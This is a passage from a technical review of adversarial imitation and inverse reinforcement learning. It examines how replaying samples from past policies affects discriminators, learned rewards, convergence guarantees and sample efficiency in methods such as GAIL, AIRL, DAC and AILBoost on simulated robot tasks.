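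The working algorithm also departs from the derivation. The derivation requires r to be the full log ratio, but Hoshino and colleagues drop the log π term and the shaping terms and train the policy on AIRL's g alone. They add an entropy bonus and a behavioural-cloning loss to the policy update. The discriminator still uses AIRL's formula, which contains the current π, but its negatives come from the buffer, so the bias in AIRL's f remains. For their transfer tests, they trained the reward for 500,000 steps, half as many as in the imitation tasks, "to avoid over-fitting to the current policy". They evidently thought the buffer had not removed policy dependence.

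### How far back uncorrected samples can reach

Chen and colleagues leave the old samples uncorrected and ask how many past policies the reward update can use before the proof of convergence fails. They assume S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and unlimited expert demonstrations. The reward is a table with a number between 0 and 1 for each state and action at each step. In each of K rounds, the algorithm raises the entries the expert visits more often than the average of the last N policies, and lowers those the expert visits less often. It then improves the policy using an estimated model of the dynamics, with a bonus for exploration and a KL penalty that keeps the new policy close to the old one.

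They measure success by regret. For any reward in the allowed class, add up the gap between the expert's return and the agent's over all K rounds. The regret is the largest such total. If it grows more slowly than K, the average gap shrinks to zero, and this is the sense in which the algorithm converges. For a fixed N, with B new trajectories per round, Chen and colleagues bound the regret by the sum of four terms, up to constants and logarithms:

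- H²S√(AK) for learning the policy
- H√(SAK) for learning the reward
- H²A(N − 1)√K for using old samples
- √(H³SAK/(BN)) for sampling noise

The third term comes from the KL penalty, which limits the change in action probabilities per round to the order of 1/√K. How often the policy visits each state-action pair therefore changes by about 1/√K per round, and the average of the last N policies differs from the current one by about N/√K. Adding this error over K rounds gives N√K, which grows more slowly than K only if N grows more slowly than √K. The main theorem states this condition as N = o(√K). Chen and colleagues extend the result to environments whose dynamics and rewards are linear in known features.

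The condition limits how fast the buffer can grow but doesn't set a particular size. Any fixed window satisfies it, including one of 20 iterations like AIRL's. A window of K^0.4 policies also satisfies it, which means keeping about 40 policies after 10,000 rounds (0.4% of the history) and 250 after a million (0.025%). A buffer that keeps everything fails the condition. Its error term grows as K^1.5, faster than the largest possible regret, so the bound guarantees nothing. Chen and colleagues report that keeping everything still works in practice and believe a sharper analysis is needed. The proof allows for a policy that moves as far as it can in the same direction every round, but a converging policy moves much less.

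The benefit of old samples is in the fourth term. The average of several policies' visit distributions is always the visit distribution of some single policy, so the buffer provides N times as many samples of that policy. Balancing the third and fourth terms gives a best window of about (S/(HAB))^(1/3) policies. With a million states, ten actions, episodes of 100 steps and one new trajectory per round, that is ten policies. With fewer states or longer episodes, the best window shrinks towards the latest policy alone.

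These numbers are unsuitable for choosing settings. Chen and colleagues also ran the algorithm in a 9 × 9 grid room with five actions and 27-step episodes, where the formula gives a best window of less than one policy, but a window of 32 worked well. At face value, the error term for that window falls below the largest possible gap only after about 17.5 million rounds, but the training runs lasted 10,000 environment steps, or about 370 episodes. The theory correctly predicts that larger rooms favour longer windows. It also provides the first proof that the algorithm can converge with uncorrected old samples if the policy changes slowly enough.

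### Answering the average of past policies

Game theory gives a reason to prefer old samples that is separate from reducing interaction with the environment. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes imitation as a game between a policy player that tries to match the expert and a reward player that looks for a reward on which the policy and the expert differ. At an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If the players are within ε of an equilibrium, the policy's return over T steps is lower than the expert's by at most an amount proportional to εT.

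Players who respond only to each other's latest move may never converge. Suppose an expert takes the left corridor 75% of the time and the right one 25% of the time. If the agent always goes left, it overuses the left corridor, so the reward player rewards going right. The agent then always goes right, the reward player rewards going left, and the two alternate forever. On average, the agent goes left 50% of the time instead of 75%. Thanh-Tung and Tran's image generator, which kept circling its eight clusters, had a similar problem.

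If the reward player responds to the average of all the agent's policies so far, it rewards going left whenever that average is below 75% and going right whenever it is above, so the average settles at 75%. In fictitious play, each player responds to the other's average in this way. By a classical result, their average strategies converge to an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. In no-regret learning, which generalises this idea, each player follows a rule whose total result is, in the long run, almost as good as that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) optimises its reward against all earlier policies in this way. It suggests follow-the-regularised-leader, which picks the best reward against the history so far, with a penalty for extreme choices, and has a total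 error that grows only as √K.

A replay buffer covering the whole run lets DAC's discriminator respond to the average policy, but the convergence result applies only to averages. In the corridor example, the average reaches 75% while each individual policy still goes entirely left or entirely right. DAC keeps the latest policy, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

Limiting how much the policy changes each round can also stop the cycling. If the agent could change its preference by only one percentage point per round, it would stay within about a point of 75% even against a reward player that used only the latest policy. Xu and colleagues analyse an algorithm like this, in which the reward responds to the newest policy and a KL penalty keeps the policy's steps small.

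A reward can reflect old policies even after their rollouts are discarded. If Chen and colleagues' algorithm uses only the latest policy (N = 1), each round adds a small multiple of ρE − ρπ to the reward table. Ignoring the limits on the entries, after k rounds the table holds the sum of all k differences, which is proportional to the expert's visits minus the average visits of all the policies so far. A neural network's weights don't store an exact sum of past differences, and later updates can overwrite earlier ones. This is why proofs that on-policy rewards converge don't contradict reports that on-policy discriminators forget.

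Chang and colleagues' method, AILBoost, resolves DAC's mismatch by returning the average policy. It builds an ensemble of policies one at a time. Each new policy enters with weight α, and all the earlier weights shrink by a factor of 1 − α. The discriminator compares the expert with the weighted ensemble, and its optimum gives the reward log(ρE/ρ_ensemble), on which the next policy trains. Overshooting is then useful because the new policy is meant to supply what the ensemble lacks. At the start of each episode, the finished ensemble runs one policy drawn at random according to the weights.

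Chang and colleagues used α = 0.05 and 100 policies in their experiments. With these settings, the newest policy has 5% of the weight, the newest 20 have 64%, and the first ten together have 1%, compared with 10% in a buffer with equal weights. They tried five values of α, from 0.95 down to 0.05, and chose the one that discounts old policies most slowly.

The boosting argument guarantees that the KL divergence between the ensemble and the expert falls if each new policy is optimal for its reward and the ensemble visits every state-action pair at least occasionally. In practice, each new policy starts from the previous one and trains for only 1,000 steps. The weights apply only to the discriminator's negatives, while SAC updates the policy using uniform samples from its own buffer.

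### Guarantees for the reward

Most of these theorems don't establish whether the final reward is useful on its own. Chen and colleagues bound the total performance of the policies π₁ to π_K, and Xu and colleagues bound the performance of a policy drawn at random from all those produced in training. An equilibrium in Swamy and colleagues' game also guarantees only the policy's performance. For example, a policy that matches the expert and a reward that is zero everywhere form an exact equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing, but that reward is worthless to a new agent.

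*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, September 2026) adds to the game a KL penalty that keeps the policy near a reference policy and a penalty on the squared size of the reward. Its algorithm estimates values from all the stored transitions, recomputing the rewards each time, but updates the reward using only the expert's data and the newest episode. No standard named method in practice combines a replay-trained policy with on-policy negatives in this way. To reach a target error ε, the algorithm needs a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε, whereas comparable earlier algorithms needed a number proportional to 1/ε². The comparison is loose, because Zhou and colleagues measure error in the penalised game, while the earlier results use the plain gap to the expert.

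The bound applies to the average policy and the average reward over all K rounds. It implies that the average policy is nearly optimal for the average reward plus the squared term that the algorithm adds for policy training. With the KL penalty, each reward has only one optimal policy. For zero reward, that is the reference policy, so zero reward is no longer a harmless answer. A new agent that fully solved the penalised problem for the average reward would end up close to the average policy, at least in the states that the average policy visits. However, the algorithm returns only the policy, not the reward.

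This is a theoretical argument for reusing an average of the rewards from all of training instead of the last reward. Luo and colleagues do something similar when they average saved copies of the discriminator. The argument assumes that the new agent finds the best policy for the reward, which an agent that learns by trial and error might not do.

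## Measurements of the discriminator during training

Anyone who suspects that a learned reward fits only the latest policy can examine the discriminator before training a new agent. Researchers have measured how well discriminators recognise expert data they were not trained on, how much their scores vary, and how sharply the scores change between similar inputs. Most of these measurements can reveal memorisation or instability, but they give little evidence of whether the discriminator would still score samples from earlier policies correctly.

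### Rejection of unseen expert samples

*Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (Tucker, Gleave and Russell, 2018) applied AIRL to Catcher and the Atari racing game Enduro. In Catcher, the player moves a paddle to catch falling blocks, gaining a point for each catch and losing one for each miss. Each Atari input contains 28,224 numbers, compared with 376 for a simulated humanoid robot, so the discriminator has many more incidental details to memorise. The demonstrations were eight trajectories from an agent trained on the true score.

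The baseline discriminator trained on one rollout of 1,024 steps at a time. Tucker and colleagues thought this was too little data, so they trained it on the last k rollouts instead, up to about 16,000 steps. They then tested the discriminator on new trajectories from the same expert. If the policy imitated the expert perfectly, the discriminator could do no better than chance and should reject 50% of these samples. A higher rate means it has learned the particular demonstrations it trained on instead of the expert's behaviour in general.

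The rejection rate, which the paper reports only as curves, fell steeply in both games as the set grew, and scores improved. On Catcher, the larger set gave the greatest improvement of any change tested, and the best agents came close to the expert, although results varied widely. On Enduro, the baseline scored zero, as a random policy does. With the larger set, agents scored some points by accelerating and staying on the road, but they kept hitting other cars and remained far below the expert's score of 400 or more. Tucker and colleagues say that more samples reduced overfitting but did not eliminate it.

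The rejection rate did not predict which remedy would help the policy most. Tucker and colleagues also tried compressing each image to a short list of numbers before passing it to the discriminator. On Enduro, a discriminator with compressed images and 1,024 steps of data rejected fewer unseen expert samples than one with raw images and the largest data set. Yet the size of the data set affected the score more than compression did. They conclude that a larger set may have benefits that the test doesn't capture.

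One such benefit may come from how they enlarged the set. They ran k policy updates, each with a new rollout, for every discriminator update. The reward stayed fixed during those k updates, so the policy had more time to learn from it. They also used each rollout in only one discriminator update, so the set was a larger batch collected over several policy updates, not a replay buffer in the usual sense. The original set contained equal numbers of expert and policy samples. If the larger one did too, each discriminator update also used more expert data, which would reduce memorisation of the demonstrations even if every policy sample were new. Measuring the effect of sample age alone would require comparing k rollouts from successive policies with k rollouts from the newest policy.

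The 50% threshold can also miss overfitting, because 50% is the correct rejection rate only when the policy matches the expert. In the three-region example, the latest policy visits B more often than the expert does, so an ideal discriminator would reject the 9% of expert samples in B. It would accept the 90% in C and could only guess about the 1% in A, for a total rejection rate of 9% to 10%. A measured rate of 40% would therefore indicate severe overfitting but still pass the test. Comparing the rejection rate on unseen expert samples with the rate on the training demonstrations would be more sensitive. Neither rate can detect forgetting, since the test includes no rollouts from earlier policies.

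Tucker and colleagues describe the larger set as a guided cost learning technique that AIRL left out, and say that the original AIRL implementation used only the most recent rollout. This contradicts the AIRL paper's appendix, which describes mixing in samples from the previous 20 iterations. Tucker and colleagues cite the code that Fu released in 2018, whose settings may differ from those used in the AIRL paper's experiments. Either way, their baseline differs from AIRL as Fu and colleagues describe running it. Even the largest set in the video-game experiments was smaller than two of the 10,000-step batches that Fu and colleagues collected for locomotion.

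### Rewards for a frozen policy

A different test is to freeze the policy and see how its rewards behave. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* runs this test on Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), a relative of GAIL that teaches simulated humanoids to move like people in motion-capture recordings. AMP's discriminator classifies pairs of successive states, without actions. The researchers trained a walking policy on 2, 5 or 10 million samples, froze it, continued to train the discriminator, and then plotted the rewards over several separate rollouts.

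The rewards varied widely in all three cases, though less after longer policy training. The paper gives no numerical variances. It attributes the variation to the discriminator learning meaningful scores only where expert or policy samples fall. The discriminator's scores elsewhere are arbitrary, and a policy update or random exploration can take the agent there. As the policy approaches the expert, fewer of its samples land in those areas. The ordinary walking runs lasted 60 million steps, so even the latest frozen policy came from the first sixth of training.

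Freezing the policy keeps it from changing during the experiment, which helps when looking for other sources of instability, but the variance in the discriminator's scores is hard to interpret. Separate rollouts pass through different states, and a useful reward should score those states differently. A constant reward would have no variance, but the agent couldn't learn from it. The researchers also removed the function that limits the discriminator's output to between 0 and 1, so a larger spread could just reflect a larger scale. A clearer test would score the same transitions repeatedly as the discriminator trained. The experiment also doesn't compare discriminators trained with and without samples from older policies, so it can't show whether a buffer of those samples would have reduced the variance.

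AMP trained good policies despite the high variance. At the end of the ordinary walking runs, it had an average pose error of 0.51 metres, the same as NEAR, which learns its reward from the demonstrations before policy training begins. AMP's error varied less across five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.07 compared with 0.15 for NEAR.

### Why a critic needs a smooth reward

Sharp differences in reward matter more when the policy update uses a replay buffer. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020) studied this problem in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* using SAM, which, like DAC, uses replayed samples both for the policy update and as the discriminator's negative examples.

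SAM trains its critic Q(s,a) towards a target of roughly

r(s,a) + γQ(s′,a′)

where a′ is the action that the policy would take in the next state s′. The target contains the critic's own estimate for the next state, which is called bootstrapping. Even with an ordinary reward, training can diverge when it combines bootstrapping, a neural network and data from other policies. In adversarial reward learning the reward adds errors of its own, and it changes as the discriminator trains.

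Suppose the discriminator has memorised one expert pair and gives it a high reward, but gives almost identical pairs low ones. GAIL estimates returns by adding up rewards over long rollouts, so this single spike makes little difference. A bootstrapped critic reproduces the spike at that pair and passes it back to the pairs that lead there. SAM updates its policy towards the actions with the highest critic estimates, so the policy may move towards the spike instead of towards generally expert-like behaviour. Blondé and colleagues call this an "overfitting cascade", because the discriminator's overfitting spreads to the critic and then to the policy.

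Replay has mixed effects on how quickly the reward changes. Successive buffers share most of their samples, so the distribution of negatives changes more slowly than the policy. But the discriminator trains on small random batches from the buffer, and two consecutive batches may come from very different mixtures of policies. Blondé and colleagues tried to stabilise the critic by rescaling returns using running averages, but this didn't help and worsened performance on two walking and hopping tasks. They suggest that the averages still reflected rewards from outdated discriminators.

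Their preferred remedy is to limit how fast the reward can change. A reward is δ-Lipschitz if

|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ δ‖x − y‖

for any two state-action pairs x and y, so δ is its maximum slope. Blondé and colleagues set out to prove that this also limits the slope of the true return, assuming deterministic dynamics and a deterministic policy. Let A be the most that the next state can change per unit change in the current pair, and B the most that the action can change per unit change in the state. Their stated limit is

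δ/√(1 − γ²C), where C = A² · max(1, B²)

The proof wrongly assumes that the square of a sum is never greater than the sum of the squares. Suppose that the state is a single number that never changes, the policy always takes the same action, and the reward is δ times the state. Then A = 1 and B = 0. With γ = 0.99, the return has a slope of δ/(1 − γ) = 100δ, but the formula gives a maximum of about 7δ. A valid limit is δ/(1 − γA√(1 + B²)) whenever the denominator is positive. A smooth reward therefore still gives a smooth return, provided that the dynamics and policy don't amplify small differences too much.

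To make the reward smoother, Blondé and colleagues use a gradient penalty, which researchers had already applied to image generators. It adds this term to the discriminator's loss:

λ · E[(‖∇D(s,a)‖ − 1)²]

The gradient norm ‖∇D‖ measures how fast the discriminator's output changes as its input changes. With the usual setting of λ = 10, the penalty is 0 when the norm is 1 and 40 when it is 3. The penalty is applied at random points on straight lines between expert samples and replayed samples. Smoothing this region should create a reward that rises gradually as the agent becomes more like the expert. Applying the penalty only around the expert's samples or only around the agent's generally gave lower scores and less stable training.

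The penalty limits the slope of D, but the slope of the reward can be much greater. SAM uses GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), so the reward's slope equals D's slope divided by 1 − D. The reward is therefore twice as steep as D where D is 0.5 and ten times as steep where D is 0.9. Blondé and colleagues argue that the agent's own samples rarely score near 1, so the reward should remain smooth in the regions the agent visits.

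### What the gradient-penalty ablations found

The ablations on simulated robots used ten demonstrations, each thinned to about 50 transitions. Without a gradient penalty, SAM's agents earned almost no reward. Spectral normalisation, which limits the size of the discriminator's weights, helped slightly, and randomly varying the labels of the expert samples helped more, but the agents still performed far worse than the expert. With the gradient penalty, they performed nearly as well as the expert. The penalty made a large difference on every task except the easiest, balancing a double pendulum.

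On-policy GAIL, in contrast, could reach peak performance without the penalty. It learned faster without the penalty on two of the five tasks and faster with it on the other three, including the humanoid. Blondé and colleagues take this as some support for their view that the bootstrapped critic makes the penalty necessary. But GAIL and SAM also differ in their negatives, as GAIL and DAC do. Testing current negatives with SAM's replay-trained critic would show which difference matters.

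The benefit may not be specific to the gradient penalty either. Orsini and colleagues found in a much larger study that ordinary regularisers such as dropout and weight decay often performed as well. Blondé and colleagues reply that these regularisers also make the network smoother, though less directly. Both studies suggest that an off-policy method needs to regularise its discriminator in some way.

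Blondé and colleagues also measured whether the penalty made the discriminator as smooth as intended. For each action the agent took during evaluation, they computed exp(−max(0, ‖∇D‖ − 1)²), which is 1 when the slope ‖∇D‖ is at most 1 and 0.37 when it is 2. The measure stayed near 0 without a penalty and near 1 with the standard one. Penalties applied around only one group of samples gave values from 0.1 to 0.7. Smoother discriminators were associated with higher returns, including when they varied λ from 0.001 to 10. These results are good evidence that the penalty smooths the discriminator as intended, but weaker evidence that smoothness itself improved the returns, because changing the penalty could affect both.

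A discriminator's scores can be noisy around the expert data even when their average looks sensible. *NEAR* added increasing amounts of noise to expert samples and scored the results with AMP's discriminator. The average score fell with distance from the original data, as it should, but the spread at any given distance was large relative to the average. The paper's AMP settings include a gradient penalty, so this penalty evidently does not guarantee a smooth reward everywhere.

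Even a smooth reward can depend on the latest policy. In the three-region example, the latest-only reward could still favour staying in A over entering B, however gradually it changed between regions. The gradient penalty addresses spikes that make critic training unstable, but it doesn't restore the low score that A would have if training included early samples.

A fixed reward can also work poorly. Blondé and colleagues tested random expert distillation, which learns a reward from the demonstrations before policy training and never updates it, so the reward cannot overfit to the latest policy. The agents still stalled at poor performance on every task, because once they resembled the expert moderately well, their rewards became almost identical and gave them little incentive to improve.

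### Discriminator accuracy and policy performance

Very high discriminator accuracy can be a warning sign. In another test, *NEAR* froze AMP's policy after 0.5, 2 or 5 million samples and retrained the discriminator. Accuracy reached 100% within 75 iterations, and the scores for the policy's movements fell to nearly zero, which leaves the agent little to learn from. *NEAR* does not establish why AMP still works, but suggests that the constantly changing policy may prevent the discriminator from reaching this state in ordinary training.

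But reducing the discriminator's accuracy doesn't necessarily improve the policy. *TAD*, published in October 2026, trained a robot model with seven billion parameters to imitate a teacher that could already put objects on a plate in simulation. Before this training, the model succeeded in 26.2% of test episodes. The table shows four of the configurations the researchers tried.

| Discriminator settings | Policy learning rate | Discriminator accuracy | Success |
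|---|---|---|---|
| States and actions, 100 updates per round | At most 0.00001 | Up to 0.998 | 25.4% |
| Eight updates per round, softened labels | At most 0.00001 | 0.7–0.8 | About 26% |
| Joint positions only, log-ratio reward, weight decay, four-batch replay | 0.000002 | About 0.78 | 26.2% |
| Same as the previous row | 0.00005 | Not reported | 68.8% |

The first discriminator separated teacher samples from student samples almost perfectly within a few rounds. The third configuration kept the latest four batches of student samples as negatives. Its discriminator was much less saturated, but success stayed at its starting level. This configuration also changed the inputs, reward formula and weight decay, so the lower accuracy can't be attributed to old samples. The second configuration had already lowered accuracy to a similar level without replay.

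With the same discriminator settings and a policy learning rate 25 times as high, success rose to 68.8%. The runs also differed in length, so the learning rate may not explain the whole gain. But in a separate run at the low rate, a method that directly used the teacher's action probabilities reached only 28.1%, which also suggests that the policy updates were too small. The poor result in the third row is therefore weak evidence about the quality of its reward or the value of replay. A later run with a gradient penalty reached 69.1%, about the same as without it, as one might expect for a method that updates its policy only on current rollouts.

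A temporary rise in success during training can also be misleading, because it need not come from an informative reward. With random rewards, the policy's success rate in training rollouts briefly peaked at 42%. This figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table, which come from separate tests without random action choices. In the last two configurations, the discriminator received only the robot's eight joint positions, so it couldn't tell whether the object was on the plate, however accurately it separated teacher from student.

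Accuracy is especially hard to compare between discriminators with and without replay, because old samples are usually easier to classify. In the three-region example, with equal numbers of expert and policy samples, the best possible accuracy is 52.5% against the latest policy and 72.5% against the half-and-half mixture. The discriminator trained on the mixture gives a new agent the more helpful reward. An accuracy of about 70% could therefore result from useful old negatives in one discriminator and from memorised demonstrations in another.

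A more relevant measurement would be to score rollouts saved from the whole training run with the final discriminator, which none of these experiments did. Very high scores for early, poor behaviour would show that the reward was unsafe to reuse. Low scores would be encouraging, but they wouldn't prove that a new agent could learn from the reward. In the three-region example, the latest-only reward ranks the saved policies correctly, with averages per step of −0.063 for the early policy, −0.013 for the latest and 0.012 for the expert. An agent that never left A would receive 0, more than the latest policy. The saved rollouts contain no such agent, but a new agent could discover that behaviour while training on the reward.

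## Comparisons of sample efficiency and stability on imitation tasks

Most published comparisons score the policy instead of the discriminator. Researchers take a benchmark task with a hand-written reward, hide that reward from the agent, and use it only to measure the policy's true return at intervals during training. A method is sample-efficient if this return approaches the expert's after few environment steps. Methods that reuse old samples are usually much more sample-efficient by this measure. But they nearly always use those samples to update both the policy and the discriminator, and they tend to change several other things too.

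### DAC against GAIL

Kostrikov and colleagues compared DAC with GAIL and behavioural cloning on a standard suite of simulated control tasks. They gave each method four demonstrations and kept only every twentieth step, because behavioural cloning is competitive with GAIL when trained on complete trajectories. Over ten random seeds, DAC reduced the number of interactions by an average factor of ten. It outperformed GAIL on every task within the first million steps, and GAIL needed many more steps to reach a similar return.

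Some of this gap comes from the choice of on-policy learner rather than from reusing old samples. In one comparison, GAIL needed about 2.5 times as many steps with TRPO as with PPO (about 25 million versus about 10 million), even though both discard each batch after using it.

DAC also makes far more updates per interaction. After an episode of 1,000 steps, it updates the discriminator 1,000 times and then the policy 1,000 times, whereas Ho and Ermon's GAIL takes one step on each per batch of rollouts. A replay buffer makes so many updates practical, since repeating them on one small batch would risk memorisation. But DAC differs from GAIL in both the number of updates and the age of the samples, so comparing the two doesn't show how much each change contributes.

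DAC's other main change is to the reward after an episode ends, which earlier implementations implicitly set to zero. This favours long episodes with GAIL's reward, but when rewards are mostly negative it favours ending the episode quickly, for example by falling over. The log-ratio reward tends to be negative early in training, when the discriminator easily recognises the agent's samples. DAC therefore adds an "absorbing state", which the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves, and the discriminator learns a reward for that state.

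This correction can determine whether a method works. Kostrikov and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push a block in as few steps as possible. With GAIL's reward and no absorbing state, the agent failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations, while DAC learned quickly. In tasks such as Hopper, where a fall ends the episode, the absorbing state may also explain some of DAC's advantage over GAIL.

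### Replay with AIRL's discriminator

In *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arnob (2020) started from DAC but used AIRL's discriminator and trained the policy with SAC. The replay buffer supplied samples for both the policy update and the discriminator's negative examples. Arnob tried four versions of the policy's reward, using either the full log ratio, f − log π, or the reward term g alone, with g depending on either the state alone or the state and action.

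A state-only g used alone did best, but the test covered only one task, a modified four-legged Ant, with one seed. Arnob considered the difference so drastic that the test did not need repeating. Hoshino and colleagues later cited this result as one of two precedents for training OPIRL's policy on g alone, so that choice rests partly on a single run.

Later evidence suggests the choice was reasonable. In a much larger set of experiments, Orsini and colleagues found that putting log π in the discriminator significantly lowered performance, mainly because it worked badly with SAC. One likely reason is that f has to offset log π for every stored sample, while log π changes with every policy update. For example, if the policy is a normal distribution whose mean used to equal a stored action but has since moved four standard deviations away, −log π for that action has risen by 8. Until the discriminator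 catches up, the log-ratio reward is too high by 8 for an action that the policy now almost never takes. Fresh rollouts rarely contain such actions. SAC also adds its own entropy bonus, so a reward that includes −log π counts randomness twice.

Across ten seeds, Arnob's method with g as the reward beat DAC on Hopper and Walker2d within a million steps and roughly matched it on HalfCheetah and Ant after two million. Both methods take their negatives from a replay buffer, and Arnob did not run on-policy AIRL, so these results can't show what old negatives contribute. Arnob also found that DAC improved when SAC replaced its usual TD3, which could account for some of the advantage.

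These programs differ even in how they value the absorbing state. Arnob computes its total reward with a formula to make training more stable, but Kostrikov and colleagues had tried the same formula and found it much less stable than letting the critic learn the value.

### OPIRL, and AIRL runs that stop early

Hoshino and colleagues compared methods including AIRL and f-IRL, which Ni and colleagues developed. Each method had one demonstration and a million environment steps. The table shows their average returns and standard deviations over five seeds.

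| Task | Expert | AIRL | f-IRL | DAC | OPIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 6,992 | 1,991 ± 1,077 | 7,579 ± 994 | 7,374 ± 57 | 7,417 ± 53 |
| Ant | 4,875 | −44 ± 67 | 3,230 ± 176 | 4,742 ± 1,669 | 4,341 ± 995 |
| Walker2d | 3,665 | 566 ± 120 | 936 ± 607 | 3,789 ± 37 | 3,776 ± 38 |
| Hopper | 3,299 | 22 ± 14 | 2,361 ± 1,172 | 3,499 ± 29 | 3,542 ± 27 |
| Humanoid | 5,277 | 187 ± 115 | 4,817 ± 875 | 5,225 ± 276 | 5,332 ± 19 |

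AIRL had hardly begun to learn on most tasks. Its scores were close to the returns of random policies, which Orsini and colleagues measured as 18 on Hopper, −59 on Ant and 123 on Humanoid. Behavioural cloning, which doesn't interact with the environment, reached 2,637 on Hopper and 2,191 on Humanoid from the same single demonstration.

Hoshino and colleagues attribute AIRL's failure to the limit of a million steps. AIRL did no better with 16 demonstrations, so a shortage of expert data probably doesn't explain the failure. At the batch size that Fu and colleagues used for locomotion, a million steps allows only 100 rounds of training, and GAIL can need 25 times as many steps. The table therefore supports the claim that AIRL is slow, but it doesn't show how well AIRL would do at convergence.

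It also doesn't show that AIRL is slow because of its negatives. f-IRL also uses only negatives from the current policy, yet it had the highest average on HalfCheetah and came within 10% of the expert on Humanoid. It was much slower than DAC on Walker2d, and it failed on two robot-arm tasks, lifting a block and opening a door, even with 16 demonstrations. Because f-IRL and AIRL differ in more than one way, comparing them can't isolate the effect of the negatives either. But f-IRL's results show that an algorithm can learn some of these tasks within a million steps without old negatives.

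OPIRL and DAC performed almost equally well on every task in the table except Ant, where both varied widely. DAC's uncorrected buffer introduces a bias that OPIRL's derivation was meant to remove, but this bias did not visibly lower DAC's return in these results.

OPIRL also supplements the learned reward with a behavioural-cloning loss, which AIRL does not have. This loss pushes the policy directly towards the expert's actions wherever the critic estimates that they are at least as good as the policy's own. When Hoshino and colleagues removed it, the agent took longer to learn.

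### Half a million agents

The comparisons so far use a few hand-picked settings per method, so tuning could greatly affect the results. Orsini and colleagues instead trained more than 500,000 agents with randomly chosen settings. They used five locomotion tasks and five tasks in which a simulated hand opened a door, used a hammer or turned a pen. Eight of the ten tasks used demonstrations from trained agents, and two used recordings of people.

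The first sweep varied 57 settings independently, including the learner, the reward formula, the network sizes and the discriminator's regulariser. The researchers then removed the clearly poor options and ran a larger sweep over the rest. They compared two values of a setting by the 95th percentile of scores among the runs with each value, which is roughly the score to expect from the best of 13 random attempts at tuning everything else.

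PPO needed far more environment interactions than SAC, TD3 and D4PG (a relative of TD3 whose critic predicts a distribution of returns), which all train from a replay buffer and performed about equally well. PPO did so much worse that it was left out of the second sweep.

This is better evidence about the policy update than DAC's comparison with GAIL, because the PPO runs also trained the discriminator on old negatives. The sweep used discriminator buffers of 300,000, one million or three million transitions for every learner. PPO collected between 256 and 8,192 transitions per update, so even the smallest buffer held samples from at least 36 rounds. Like the original AIRL, these runs combined an on-policy learner with older negatives, and they were still slow. Methods such as DAC therefore probably get most of their speed from reusing samples to train the policy.

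Larger discriminator buffers worked best, but even the smallest held 300,000 transitions, more than the roughly 200,000 in AIRL's window of 20 iterations. All three sizes also give the same negatives for the first 300,000 steps, until the smallest buffer starts to discard transitions. The result therefore suggests that a very long history is better than a long one. No run used only the latest policy's samples, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of including old negatives. Adding a much smaller buffer to the sweep would have tested that effect.

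The scoring method also favours settings that learn quickly over those that learn slowly but finish well. Orsini and colleagues evaluated each agent ten times during training and averaged the results, so an agent that improved steadily and matched the expert only at the end would score about half as much as one that matched the expert almost immediately. On Humanoid, for example, the 95th percentile in the second sweep was 0.87 of the expert's level at the end of training but only 0.53 averaged over the whole run.

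Spectral normalisation was the best regulariser overall, but agents did very well without an explicit regulariser on the four easiest locomotion tasks. An unregularised discriminator did best with a learning rate of 0.000001, at least 100 times lower than the policy's best rate. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this slow learning acts as a regulariser. It may also partly replace a buffer, because a discriminator that changes slowly reflects many recent policies instead of only the last one.

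Several choices that papers often treat as minor had large effects. Rescaling the observations often mattered more than the choice of learner or reward formula, and it could help or hurt depending on the task. The log ratio was the best reward formula for demonstrations from trained agents, while GAIL's reward was best for human demonstrations. A comparison of two complete methods on one set of demonstrations may therefore reflect these choices more than the use of replay.

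### Giving old samples less weight

AILBoost and DAC both use replay and the same base learner, so comparing them comes closer to testing the effect of the negatives alone. Chang and colleagues ran both on five DeepMind Control Suite tasks, with one, five or ten demonstrations and three seeds. AILBoost, which gives older negatives less weight than DAC does, had higher average scores and consistently matched the expert from one demonstration.

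Chang and colleagues estimate that AILBoost has only about a 50% chance of beating DAC on a randomly chosen task. Its average performance is still clearly higher, so a few tasks must account for most of the gain. Its lead was larger on harder tasks, such as making a humanoid stand. On two tasks with camera images as input, it performed as well as DAC or better.

Besides giving old samples less weight, AILBoost differs from DAC by returning an ensemble of policies, using another discriminator loss, and alternating between 100 discriminator updates and 1,000 policy updates. When Chang and colleagues made more policy updates for each discriminator update, AILBoost needed significantly more interactions. They also tuned three settings specific to AILBoost, including the weight. Testing DAC with weighted negatives and no other change would show whether giving old samples less weight helps.

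### Replay without a separate discriminator

More recent work has not settled the role of old negatives. In *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor-Critic Stabilization*, Sen and Bhatnagar (2025) compared a new replay-based method with GAIL on BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot that walks over uneven ground. With 100 demonstrations, their agent reached a return of about 300, close to the expert's, in 200,000 steps. GAIL learned more slowly and levelled off at a lower return.

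The method replaces the discriminator with fixed rewards of 0 for the expert's samples and −log 2 (about −0.69) for everything in the agent's buffer, and builds these values directly into the critic's training targets. Unlike a discriminator's output, these rewards don't change as the policy improves. The method also uses two critics to avoid overestimating returns and a policy network that cannot produce actions outside the allowed range. The result is further evidence that replay can speed up imitation, but it provides little evidence about which samples a discriminator should be trained on, because the method changes so many things at once and was tested on only one task.

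### When interactions are cheap

Sample efficiency matters most on physical robots, where each interaction takes time and wears out the hardware. In simulation, it matters less when the simulator is fast. Chirra and colleagues note that simulators running on graphics processors have made some reinforcement learning experiments up to 1,000 times faster. At that speed, the 25 million steps that GAIL may need would take no longer than 25,000 steps did before. But a faster simulator doesn't shorten network updates, and DAC makes one discriminator update and one policy update per environment step. An on-policy method that needs ten times as many steps could therefore finish sooner.

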